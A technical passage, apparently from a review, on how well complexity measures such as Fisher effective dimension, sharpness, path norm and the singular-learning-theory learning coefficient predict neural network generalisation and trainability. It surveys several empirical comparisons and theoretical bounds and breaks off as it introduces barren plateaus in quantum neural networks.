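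Jiang and colleagues therefore varied seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Three options for each gave them $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks to train on CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at a cross-entropy loss of about 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted much of the difference in performance.

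They scored more than 40 measures in three ways. One was Kendall's correlation over all pairs of networks. Another was Kendall's correlation among networks that differ in only one setting, averaged first for each setting and then over all seven settings. To show the difference, they considered a measure that reflects depth perfectly but is otherwise random. It scores 0.36 over all pairs, which looks respectable, but only 0.11 when one setting is varied at a time.

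Their third score uses mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose we already know up to two of the settings for each network in a pair. We then find out which network has the higher value of the measure, and calculate how much this reduces our uncertainty about which has the larger gap. The score is the lowest result over all choices of known settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that, for at least one choice of known settings, the measure adds no information about which network has the larger gap.

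### What the 2019 comparison found

The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm is the only one of these measures that uses the Fisher matrix. It comes from $\theta^\top F\theta$, which measures how much the predictions change when we scale up all the weights together. Worst-case sharpness is higher when a smaller change to the weights, in the most damaging direction, raises the training error to 10%. As with PAC-Bayes flatness, the magnitude-aware version allows larger changes to larger weights.

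| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time | Depth only | Width only | Information beyond two settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | −0.553 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.024 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes flatness | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.896 | 0.195 | 0.024 |
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.054 |

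The worst-case sharpness measure did best, with a score of 0.516. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true generalisation gaps plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which scored 0.487. Several measures based on the size of the weights ranked networks in the wrong order. One of them, from a bound that multiplies the largest singular values of the layers, scored −0.434.

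The first row provides the baseline that the size experiments of Abbas and colleagues lacked. Reversing its signs gives the scores of $1/d$, which are 0.909 for depth and 0.171 for width. The path norm and the Fisher–Rao norm score barely higher than $1/d$ for width, and the best sharpness measure scores lower than $1/d$ for depth.

The Fisher–Rao norm doesn't change when we rescale the layers. In the model $w_1w_2x+b$, $\theta^\top F\theta$ is $4+b^2$ at both of the settings above. But the norm still predicts the effect of depth in the wrong direction, so a measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still be a poor predictor. This result doesn't tell us whether effective dimension predicts well, because the norm summarises the sensitivity of the predictions along one direction in parameter space rather than the whole spectrum of $F$.

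### Looking for the worst case

An average can hide consistent failures. If a measure is always right in nine types of comparison and always wrong in a tenth, its average error is only 10%. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst result.

They trained networks in 1,000 configurations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples, with ten random seeds for each configuration. They then compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one of these settings, such as depth 2 and depth 3. Each comparison, which they call an environment, contains 100 pairs of trained networks. The sign-error is the proportion of these pairs for which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, with more weight on pairs whose gaps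 clearly differ.

Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures. Every one of them had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time. This is a very strict standard, and the theorem of Gastpar and colleagues gives little reason to expect a measure that works everywhere. Where the failures occur is more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted that the gap shrinks with more training data. However, some measures based on the size of the weights grew with more data, especially in small, shallow networks.
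- Many measures failed in most of the environments where depth changed. Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes flatness worked well for some changes, such as from depth 3 to depth 4, but failed completely from depth 4 to depth 5.
- Width had so little effect that only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the researchers removed those dominated by noise. Even in these, every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%.

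The last result matters for effective dimension because much of the evidence for that measure comes from changing network width. When wider networks generalise only slightly better, random variation between training runs can be larger than the effect the measure has to predict.

Both comparisons used fairly small convolutional networks on the same two image datasets. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) later studied more modern models, including transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Sharpness had done well in 2019, but in these models, versions of it that correct for rescaling generally didn't correlate well with generalisation. They did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper models did better on data from a different source than the training data.

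Other notions of dimension have had similar problems. Some researchers have proposed predicting generalisation from the fractal dimension of the path that the weights follow during training, which is different from the effective dimension of the Fisher matrix or the Hessian. Tan and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), found that differences in training settings could account for some of its reported correlation with generalisation. The fractal dimension also failed to predict how well networks trained from poor initialisations generalise.

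### Small changes to training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked whether a complexity measure stays stable when a network's performance does. They tested measures by adding training examples, continuing to train after the network fit its data, or making the data harder. In each case, they also made small changes to the optimiser or learning rate that had little effect on test error.

The path norm was especially unstable. It matters here because it matched or beat effective dimension in many of Maddox's comparisons, and because it doesn't change when we rescale the layers. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. When they used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a common optimiser, and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added training examples.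 With Adam, another common optimiser, it was around 0.1 and changed direction as the number of examples grew. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started above 100,000 and fell by a factor of about 10,000.

The same thing happened with random labels. When they trained with SGD, the path norm fell as they randomised more of the labels at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at a learning rate of 0.1. Someone who ran only the second experiment might conclude that the path norm detects memorisation. Abbas and colleagues interpreted the rise in effective dimension with random labels in the same way. Their result would be more convincing if it held across learning rates and optimisers.

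With Adam, the path norm also kept rising long after training accuracy reached 100%, although the test error stayed about the same. Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser was still making the network more confident without changing its classifications. MacKay's measure could change for the same reason, since a classifier's Fisher eigenvalues shrink as it becomes more confident.

Their most artificial test uses networks with normalisation layers, where multiplying all the trained weights by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged. They prove that training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching change in weight decay can make the weights ever larger while producing exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training. In an experiment on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude, while test error barely changed.

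The Fisher effective dimension would pass this test, but MacKay's measure would fail it at a fixed $z$. Larger weights shrink all the Fisher eigenvalues by the same factor, which the trace normalisation in the Fisher effective dimension cancels.

### A stable measure that misses the difficulty of the data

One PAC-Bayes measure, which combines the size of the weights with how much noise they tolerate, was less sensitive to the choice of optimiser than the path norm. But when Zhang and Louis trained the same network on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the measure was almost the same for all three, even though the test errors clearly differed.

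A measure based on functions instead of weights did better. Give the network random weights, and let $P$ be the probability that it classifies every training example correctly. For two classes, a network drawn at random from those that fit the data has, with high probability, an expected error $\epsilon$ that satisfies

$$-\log(1-\epsilon)<\frac{\log\frac1P+\log n+\log\frac1\delta+\log\frac1{\delta'}}{n-1}.$$

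Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of an unrepresentative training set, and $\delta'$ is the allowed chance of an unlucky draw of the network. With 10,000 examples, $P=e^{-1000}$ and $\delta=\delta'=0.05$, the error bound is about 10%. For random labels, $P$ averages $2^{-10{,}000}$, which gives a bound of about 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

This is similar to the bound Wilson uses, except that $P$ covers every function that fits the data, not just one. Zhang and Louis estimated $P$ with a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide version of the network. The resulting bound ranked the three datasets correctly and rose steadily with label noise. It also passed a test in which they shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network doesn't use the positions of pixels, so applying the same shuffle to every image left its test error at about 3% and the bound at 14%.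 Shuffling the training and test images independently destroyed the pattern, which raised the test error to about 50% and the bound to 53%.

The bound doesn't depend on the optimiser or learning rate, so it can't help anyone choose either. The Gaussian process also can't represent how networks learn new features during training. The guarantee is for a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, and the network that training finds may behave differently.

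Zhang and Louis also examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which Wilson uses to argue that large networks can be simple. They found that much of the bound came from the training error of the compressed network, which was large even though the original network could fit its data almost perfectly. The complexity term hardly changed as they added training data. That may not be a fault, because a fixed pattern needn't take more bits to describe when there are more examples of it. But the large training error means that the bound is more informative about the compressed network than about the original.

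### Stability is not enough

To compare measures more systematically, Zhang and Louis took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated the typical ratio between the two runs' values of each measure. The ratio was around $10^{20}$ for the product of the layers' norms, about 2.9 for the path norm, and about 1.7 for the PAC-Bayes measure above. A magnitude-aware version of the PAC-Bayes measure did much better, with a ratio of about 1.09.

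The parameter count had a perfect ratio of 1 because they compared only runs with the same architecture. They acknowledge that a stable measure can still be a poor guide to generalisation. The ratio also depends on the units of the measure. Replacing the product of norms with its tenth root would reduce the ratio from $10^{20}$ to 100 without changing how it ranks any pair of networks. A fairer test would compare the variation between equally good networks with the variation between good and bad ones.

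Some researchers object that a measure should depend on the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should detect such changes when they affect predictions, but they criticise measures that change greatly when predictions and test error do not.

### A test for effective dimension

Jiang and colleagues, Dziugaite and colleagues, and Zhang and Louis together tested dozens of measures, but not the Fisher effective dimension or MacKay's measure. Their methods suggest what a convincing test of those two would involve.

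The main experiment would train networks with the same number of parameters $d$ to the same loss, using entirely correct labels. Because $d$ would be fixed, dividing by it couldn't create a correlation. The researchers would vary the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay, one at a time and in combination. They would fix $n$, $\gamma$ and $z$ in advance, and compare effective dimension with the path norm, magnitude-aware sharpness and these training settings.

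A second experiment would vary the size of the training set. The unadjusted Fisher effective dimension would probably fail this test, because it tends to grow with $n$ while the generalisation gap shrinks. A fairer test would divide it by $n$, as in the formulas for linear models. Dziugaite and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the measures they tested. The experiment should also include several datasets, to check whether effective dimension is higher for those with larger gaps.

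The researchers would then recalculate the measure after rescaling the layers of each trained network, and again after training for longer. Neither change should affect the ranking of networks much if their test performance stays the same. For small networks, they could use both the exact Fisher matrix and K-FAC to find out whether any failure comes from effective dimension itself or from the approximation.

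## The learning coefficient and networks with a degenerate Fisher matrix

Measures such as MacKay's describe a minimum of the loss by its curvature. In directions where the curvature is zero, the loss may be constant, or it may rise too gently to affect the second derivatives. The learning coefficient, a number from the statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, distinguishes these cases.

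### Why a degenerate Fisher matrix breaks the classical theory

The classical theory behind Akaike's criterion approximates the expected loss near its minimum with a quadratic. Under this approximation, $n$ examples determine the parameters to within about $1/\sqrt{n\lambda}$ along a direction with Fisher eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, this error is infinite and the derivation fails.

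In the model $y=w^2x$ plus noise, the Fisher information is zero when the true value of $w$ is 0, because the derivative of the prediction, $2wx$, is zero there. But $w$ still matters, because the expected loss rises in proportion to $w^4$. A sample of $n$ examples is enough to distinguish $w$ from zero once $nw^4$ is about 1, so it determines $w$ to within about $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 examples this is 0.1, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary parameter.

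*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has full rank everywhere. Any other model is singular. Neural networks are singular, so the full-rank assumption in Abbas and colleagues' bounds is a problem.

### Counting the settings with low loss

Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Watanabe showed that as $\epsilon$ shrinks,

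$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\mu}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive whole number. If $m=1$, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^\mu$.

For the loss $w^2$, the values of $w$ with loss below $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the learning coefficient is 1/2. For $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the coefficient is 1/4. For $w_1^2+w_2^4$, the width of the low-loss region is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ and its height to $\epsilon^{1/4}$, so its area is proportional to $\epsilon^{3/4}$ and the coefficient is 3/4.

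| Expected loss | Hessian rank at the minimum | Low-loss volume | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ having no effect | 1 | proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4$ | 1 | about $3.5\,\epsilon^{3/4}$ | 3/4 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 2 | $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 |

Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, so a regular model with $d$ parameters has a coefficient of $d/2$. Twice the coefficient is therefore the number to compare with an effective dimension. The third and fourth losses have the same Hessian at the minimum, so any measure calculated from that matrix has the same value for both, but their learning coefficients differ.

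The coefficient $\mu$ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting with low enough loss when an already small $\epsilon$ is halved.

Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, so it passes the rescaling test that MacKay's measure and the Fisher effective dimension failed. If the model $w_1w_2x+b$ matches the true distribution at the weights $(1,1)$, its learning coefficient is 1 both there and at the equivalent weights $(10,0.1)$.

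### What the coefficient says about generalisation

Watanabe's main result concerns Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, summarise it. For large $n$, the expected loss of the averaged prediction is, on average,

$$L_0+\frac{\mu}{n}$$

plus smaller terms, where $L_0$ is the lowest expected loss that any setting achieves. With 1,000 examples, a regular model with two parameters has an excess loss of about 0.001, while a model whose expected loss behaves like $w_1^2+w_2^4$ has an excess of 0.00075.

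This formula gives the expected loss, not the generalisation gap. In Watanabe's theory, the gap of the averaged prediction is about $2\nu/n$, where $\nu$ is a separate quantity, the singular fluctuation. When a regular model matches the true distribution, $\mu$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, and the gap is Akaike's $d/n$. In singular models, $\mu$ and $\nu$ can differ.

The formula also doesn't apply to a single trained network. Averaging over parameter settings reduces the effect of noise along poorly determined directions, whereas training produces one setting, which may fit that noise. In a singular model, the best-fitting setting can have a much larger excess loss than the Bayesian average.

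The theory does predict which settings get the most posterior weight. The negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is roughly $n$ times the region's lowest training loss, plus $\mu\log n$, so a smaller total means more weight. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.30 and a coefficient of 100, and another has a loss of 0.31 and a coefficient of 20. With 50,000 examples, the second region's higher loss adds 500 to its total relative to the first, but its lower coefficient subtracts 866, so the second region has more weight. With 200,000 examples, the higher loss adds 2,000 and the lower coefficient subtracts only 976, so the first region has more weight.

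### Estimating the local coefficient

Exact values are known for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient, which counts only low-loss settings near a chosen minimum $\theta^\star$, and estimate it by sampling. Their estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{n}{\log n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(\theta)]-L_n(\theta^\star)\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the training loss. The average is over random settings near $\theta^\star$, drawn with probability proportional to

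$$\exp\left(-\frac{n}{\log n}L_n(\theta)-\frac a2\|\theta-\theta^\star\|^2\right).$$

The second term pulls the samples back towards $\theta^\star$ with strength $a$. The sampler starts at the trained weights and takes small, noisy gradient steps, each computed on a small batch of examples. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. With 60,000 examples, an average loss of 0.03 over the samples and a loss of 0.01 at the trained weights give an estimate of about 109.

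We can see what the estimate measures by taking a loss that is exactly quadratic, with Hessian eigenvalues $h_i$. The samples then follow a Gaussian distribution, and the formula becomes

$$\hat\mu=\frac12\sum_i\frac{h_i}{h_i+z},\qquad z=\frac{a\log n}{n}.$$

This is half of MacKay's measure. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of $a$, even though the true coefficient doesn't. The four-parameter model from earlier has a true coefficient of 2. With 60,000 examples, the estimate is 1.98 if $a=1$ and 1.39 if $a=100$. The formula also shows why rescaling the layers can change the estimate. Furman and Lau correct for this by adjusting the size of the sampling steps in each direction.

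There are several other problems in practice:

- Using small batches removes the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.
- The theory requires a minimum of the expected loss, but training can only find a setting with low training loss. If the sampler finds settings with lower loss than the trained weights, the estimate can be negative.
- The sampler can become unstable. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which studies networks that generalise long after fitting their training data, reports having to tune its settings to keep the calculation stable.

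Furman and Lau tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn. For these networks, Miki Aoyagi had derived the exact global coefficient, the smallest local coefficient among the best weight settings. The estimates closely matched the exact values for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the estimates also agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. In both tests, the researchers generated the data from randomly chosen weights and measured the coefficient at those weights. The tests therefore don't show how accurate the method is at the imperfect minima that training finds.

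### The coefficient and the rank of the Hessian

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that at any local minimum of the expected loss,

$$\text{rank of the Hessian}\le 2\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is now the local coefficient. MacKay's measure never exceeds the rank, so it is also at most $2\mu$ if we calculate it from the same Hessian. The theorem requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh or GELU meet this condition, but ReLU networks generally don't.

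The proof changes coordinates so that the loss minus its minimum becomes $\|u\|^2+R(v)$, where $u$ has one coordinate for each nonzero eigenvalue and $R$ is never negative. Without $R$, the coefficient would be half the rank. Adding $R$ can't lower the coefficient, because it can only raise the loss and so leave fewer low-loss settings. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^4$, the rank is 1 and $2\mu$ is 1.5.

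Kurumadani (2026) shows in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that the learning coefficient is at most half the rank of the Fisher matrix plus a term for the degenerate directions. In a tanh network with one input, one output and 11 hidden units, the Fisher matrix has rank 2 if the true function needs only one hidden unit and all the weights of the other ten are zero.

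Kurumadani calculates the extra term as the number of items we could buy in an imaginary shop. The prices are the powers in the activation function's Taylor series, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. In this example there is one item at each price, and the budget is 10, the number of redundant input weights. The first three items cost 9 in total, and the remaining 1 buys a seventh of the fourth item, which costs 7. The extra term is therefore about 3.14, so $2\mu$ is at most $2+3.14=5.14$. This bound is more than twice the rank of the Fisher matrix but far below the network's 22 parameters.

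### A bound on the generalisation gap

Muta and Imaizumi also use the rank theorem to bound the generalisation gap near a setting $\theta_0$ that minimises the expected loss. They cover the losses of all networks in a small ball of radius $\delta$ around $\theta_0$ with patches of size $\tau$, and show that the number needed is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{2L}{\tau-C\delta^2}\right)^{2\mu}\quad\text{for }\tau>C\delta^2,$$

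where $L$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. With probability at least $1-e^{-n\eta^2/2B^2}$, the gap throughout the ball is then at most

$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\mu LB}{n}}+C'\delta^2+\eta,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss in the ball and $C'$ is another constant.

This result requires an analytic loss and two further assumptions. The first is realisability, which means that some choice of the network's parameters predicts as well as any function could. The second is that the covariance matrix of the loss gradients at $\theta_0$ is at most a constant multiple of the Hessian. The usual log-probability loss satisfies the second assumption, but realisability is hard to check for real images or text.

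The bound has an advantage over the local theorem of Abbas and colleagues because its centre $\theta_0$ doesn't depend on the training sample, so it covers trained weights that fall inside the ball. However, we don't know where $\theta_0$ is, so we can't tell whether they do. The term $C'\delta^2$ also doesn't shrink with more data. The other constants are large too. With $L=B=1$ and $\mu=100$, the first term alone falls below 1 only with more than 1.8 million examples.

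This bound doesn't need the learning coefficient. The proof first derives the number of patches with the Hessian's rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with $2\mu$, which is at least as large. Keeping the rank would give a bound that is at least as tight, so the higher-order behaviour that distinguishes $\mu$ from half the rank doesn't improve the bound.

Muta and Imaizumi also ran experiments on small networks. With GELU units, twice the estimated coefficient was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues, but the results with ReLU units didn't clearly support this. They suggest using the estimate to decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero, because $2\mu$ can't be lower than the rank. But this guarantee applies to the true coefficient, whereas for a quadratic loss, twice the estimate equals MacKay's measure, which is always lower than the rank. With their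 sampling settings, $z$ is about 0.007, so the estimate would mostly miss eigenvalues well below this value.

### A description length based on the Fisher matrix

Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, start from the Fisher matrix itself. Like Berezniuk and colleagues, they measure complexity by description length. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\sigma^2$ on each weight, the complexity is approximately

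$$\frac12\sum_i\log(1+n\sigma^2\lambda_i),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the Fisher eigenvalues at the trained weights. The Fisher effective dimension uses almost the same sum, but it normalises the eigenvalues and divides by a logarithm.

For the four-parameter model with $n=60{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, Sun and Nielsen's complexity is about 17.7, while the classical penalty of $\frac d2\log n$ is 22.0. Adding a parameter that doesn't affect the predictions raises the classical penalty by 5.5 but doesn't change Sun and Nielsen's complexity.

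They describe small eigenvalues as a "negative complexity" that makes a network simpler as it gains parameters. But in the formula, a small eigenvalue only cancels the penalty for its own direction, so no direction contributes less than zero. Extra parameters can reduce the total only if they lead training to parameter values with smaller eigenvalues in other directions.

The derivation uses a quadratic approximation, so a direction in which the loss rises as $w^4$ adds nothing to the complexity. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^4$, the derived complexity grows as $\frac12\log n$, but the true description length grows as $\frac34\log n$.

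Another assumption is that the network predicts every training label with near certainty. A classifier's Fisher eigenvalues shrink as it becomes more confident, so under this assumption the complexity goes to zero, even for a network that has memorised random labels. The formula leaves out the information needed to describe the very large weights that such certainty usually requires.

Sun and Nielsen leave experiments and higher-order terms to future work. They say their aim is to explain why networks have short descriptions, not to bound the generalisation gap.

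### Does the coefficient track test performance?

The most direct evidence comes from Lau and colleagues, who trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated learning coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to nearly zero. This is a better test than changing the width or randomising labels, because the architecture is fixed and the labels are correct. However, the experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, and when only the learning rate varies, it would rank the networks as well as the coefficient does. ResNet18 also uses ReLU units, so the rank theorem doesn't apply to it.

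In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues (2025) compressed Pythia language models in several ways, including storing each weight with fewer bits. The estimated learning coefficient correlated closely with how much they could compress a model. This supports reading the coefficient as a description length, but it doesn't test whether the coefficient predicts performance on new data.

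Examples from Muta and Imaizumi are a reason for caution. They consider a linear network with three weight matrices and 23 parameters, and three parameter settings at which the network predicts zero for every input. Their formula gives local coefficients of 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The network performs identically on any test set at all three settings, so the differences between the coefficients can't reflect differences in generalisation. The settings aren't related by a smooth change of variables, so the examples don't contradict the invariance result.

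Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. Its main results describe learning as the amount of data grows without limit, while the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. To do so, a network must favour functions that resemble the patterns in real data. The theory shows that Bayesian learning favours parameter settings with low learning coefficients, but not that these settings represent simple or realistic functions.

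A model that predicts $g(x)+w^3x$, where $g$ is any complicated function, illustrates the objection. If the truth is $g$, the expected loss near $w=0$ rises as $w^6$, so the coefficient is 1/6. If the truth is $g(x)+x$, the loss near $w=1$ is quadratic and the coefficient is 1/2. The lower coefficient favours $g$, however complicated $g$ is, just because of how we wrote the formula.

One reply is that real architectures aren't arbitrary. Experiments are needed to show whether low coefficients go with realistic functions in these networks, and the ResNet18 results suggest that they sometimes do. Another reply is that the coefficient is useful even if it doesn't explain generalisation. For example, Kurumadani cites work by Hoogland and colleagues, who tracked the estimated coefficient as transformers trained and used it to divide training into stages. Many of these stages coincided with changes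 in how the models worked internally.

These replies support using the coefficient to study trained networks, but they don't address Skalse's point about limited data. Addressing it would require showing why, in common architectures, the functions needed for real data have low coefficients.

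## Why the Fisher spectrum might predict trainability

The Fisher spectrum could predict trainability because its eigenvalues can describe the shape of the loss that an optimiser descends. Near a good fit, where the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian, the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and progress is slow in directions with small eigenvalues.

### Gradient descent on a quadratic loss

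Take a loss that is exactly quadratic, with Hessian eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Let $e_i$ be the error along eigenvector $i$, meaning the distance still to go to the minimum. The loss above its minimum is $\tfrac12\sum\lambda_ie_i^2$, and its slope along eigenvector $i$ is $\lambda_ie_i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the error to

$$(1-\eta\lambda_i)\,e_i.$$

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) explains that the error grows if $\eta\lambda_i$ is more than 2, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. The step size must therefore be below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, even though the flatter directions could take much larger steps.

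For the four-parameter model from earlier, this limit is about 0.56. The table shows what happens with a step size of $1/3.6$, or about 0.28.

| Eigenvalue | Error left after one step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.36 | 90% | 22 |
| 0.036 | 99% | about 230 |
| 0.004 | 99.9% | about 2,070 |

If the initial errors are equal in all four directions, one step cuts the loss to about 8% of its starting value, and 17 steps bring it below 1%. If all the error is along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, reaching 1% takes about 2,070 steps. Even the best constant step size would only halve that number.

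Training speed therefore depends on where the target lies as well as on the spectrum. If all the eigenvalues of a quadratic loss are equal, a single step of the right size reaches the minimum from any starting point. With unequal eigenvalues, training is slow only if much of the loss comes from directions with small eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of zero doesn't slow training, because errors in its direction don't raise the loss.

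The Fisher matrix at the starting weights doesn't depend on the training labels, so it contains no information about where the target lies. For instance, it can't explain why the networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained took longer to fit random labels than true ones.

### Wide networks with random weights

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how the spectrum depends on network width. They studied fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights and a fixed number of outputs, in the limit where every hidden layer is very wide. Doubling the width halves the average eigenvalue but doubles the largest one. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed threshold grows at most in proportion to the width, while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so the share of eigenvalues close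 to zero increases.

They used the largest eigenvalue to predict which learning rates (step sizes) would work. With momentum, where each step also repeats a fraction $\mu$ of the previous one, gradient descent can converge to a minimum with zero squared error only if

$$\eta<\frac{2(1+\mu)}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

The limit is therefore inversely proportional to the width, and lower for deeper networks. Karakida and colleagues tested it on networks with three hidden layers and $\mu=0.9$. On artificial data, training diverged above the predicted limit. The prediction also worked well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with small batches, although the theory assumes the final weights have the same statistics as the random initial ones.

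This is good evidence that the spectrum can predict whether training diverges, but it doesn't show that wide networks train slowly. With a fixed number of training examples, the formulas of Karakida and colleagues imply that all the nonzero eigenvalues grow in proportion to the width. If the step size shrinks at the same rate, every $\eta\lambda_i$ stays the same and the loss falls just as fast. The additional parameters only add zero eigenvalues, so a concentration of eigenvalues near zero is not enough to predict slow training.

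### Optimisers that rescale their steps

The argument so far assumes plain gradient descent. The natural gradient method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which makes steps longer in directions with small eigenvalues. If the loss is quadratic and its Hessian equals the Fisher matrix, with all eigenvalues positive, the method reaches the minimum in one step, however much the eigenvalues differ.

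Eigenvalues close to zero make the inverse unstable, so researchers add a damping constant $\varepsilon$ to each eigenvalue before inverting. A damped step of size 1 then removes a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\varepsilon)$ of the error in direction $i$. These fractions are the terms of MacKay's measure, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $z$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error in the slowest direction of the four-parameter model falls tenfold in 59 steps instead of about 2,070.

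Inverting the Fisher matrix of a large network is impractical without approximations, and the Adam optimiser is much more common. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. This can even out the spectrum if the eigenvectors roughly line up with individual parameters, but it helps less if each eigenvector mixes many parameters.

The stability limit for Adam depends on the Hessian after this rescaling. In experiments that used the whole training set for every step, *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that the largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian settled at about $38/\eta$. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the original Hessian's largest eigenvalue can keep rising meanwhile. Abbas and colleagues used Adam in their training comparison, so the Fisher spectrum they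 measured isn't the one that limited their step size.

### The edge of stability

A network's loss isn't quadratic, and the eigenvalues of its Hessian change during training. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the largest eigenvalue. It usually rose until it reached $2/\eta$, the value above which gradient descent on a quadratic loss would diverge. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, and the loss briefly jumped. After that, the eigenvalue stayed at or just above $2/\eta$, while the loss still fell over many steps, though unevenly. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

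Reducing the step size partway through a run made the largest eigenvalue start rising again until it reached the new, higher limit, so the step size had been controlling the eigenvalue rather than the other way round.

The spectrum at the start of training can therefore be a poor guide to the best step size. When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its largest eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The quadratic rule would allow a step size of 0.32 at the start but only 0.0009 at the peak. Staying below the limit is also slow. In a small network with cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps with a step size that never reached the limit and 1,000 with a larger step size that did.

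These results weaken the argument less for very wide networks, where Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue rises less. The results also don't carry over directly to training on small batches, where the step size and batch size still strongly affect the largest eigenvalue, but it doesn't settle at $2/\eta$.

### Barren plateaus

A quantum neural network encodes an input in the state of several qubits, applies gates whose adjustable angles are the network's parameters, and measures the qubits. Each measurement gives a random result, so estimating a probability or gradient requires many runs of the circuit.

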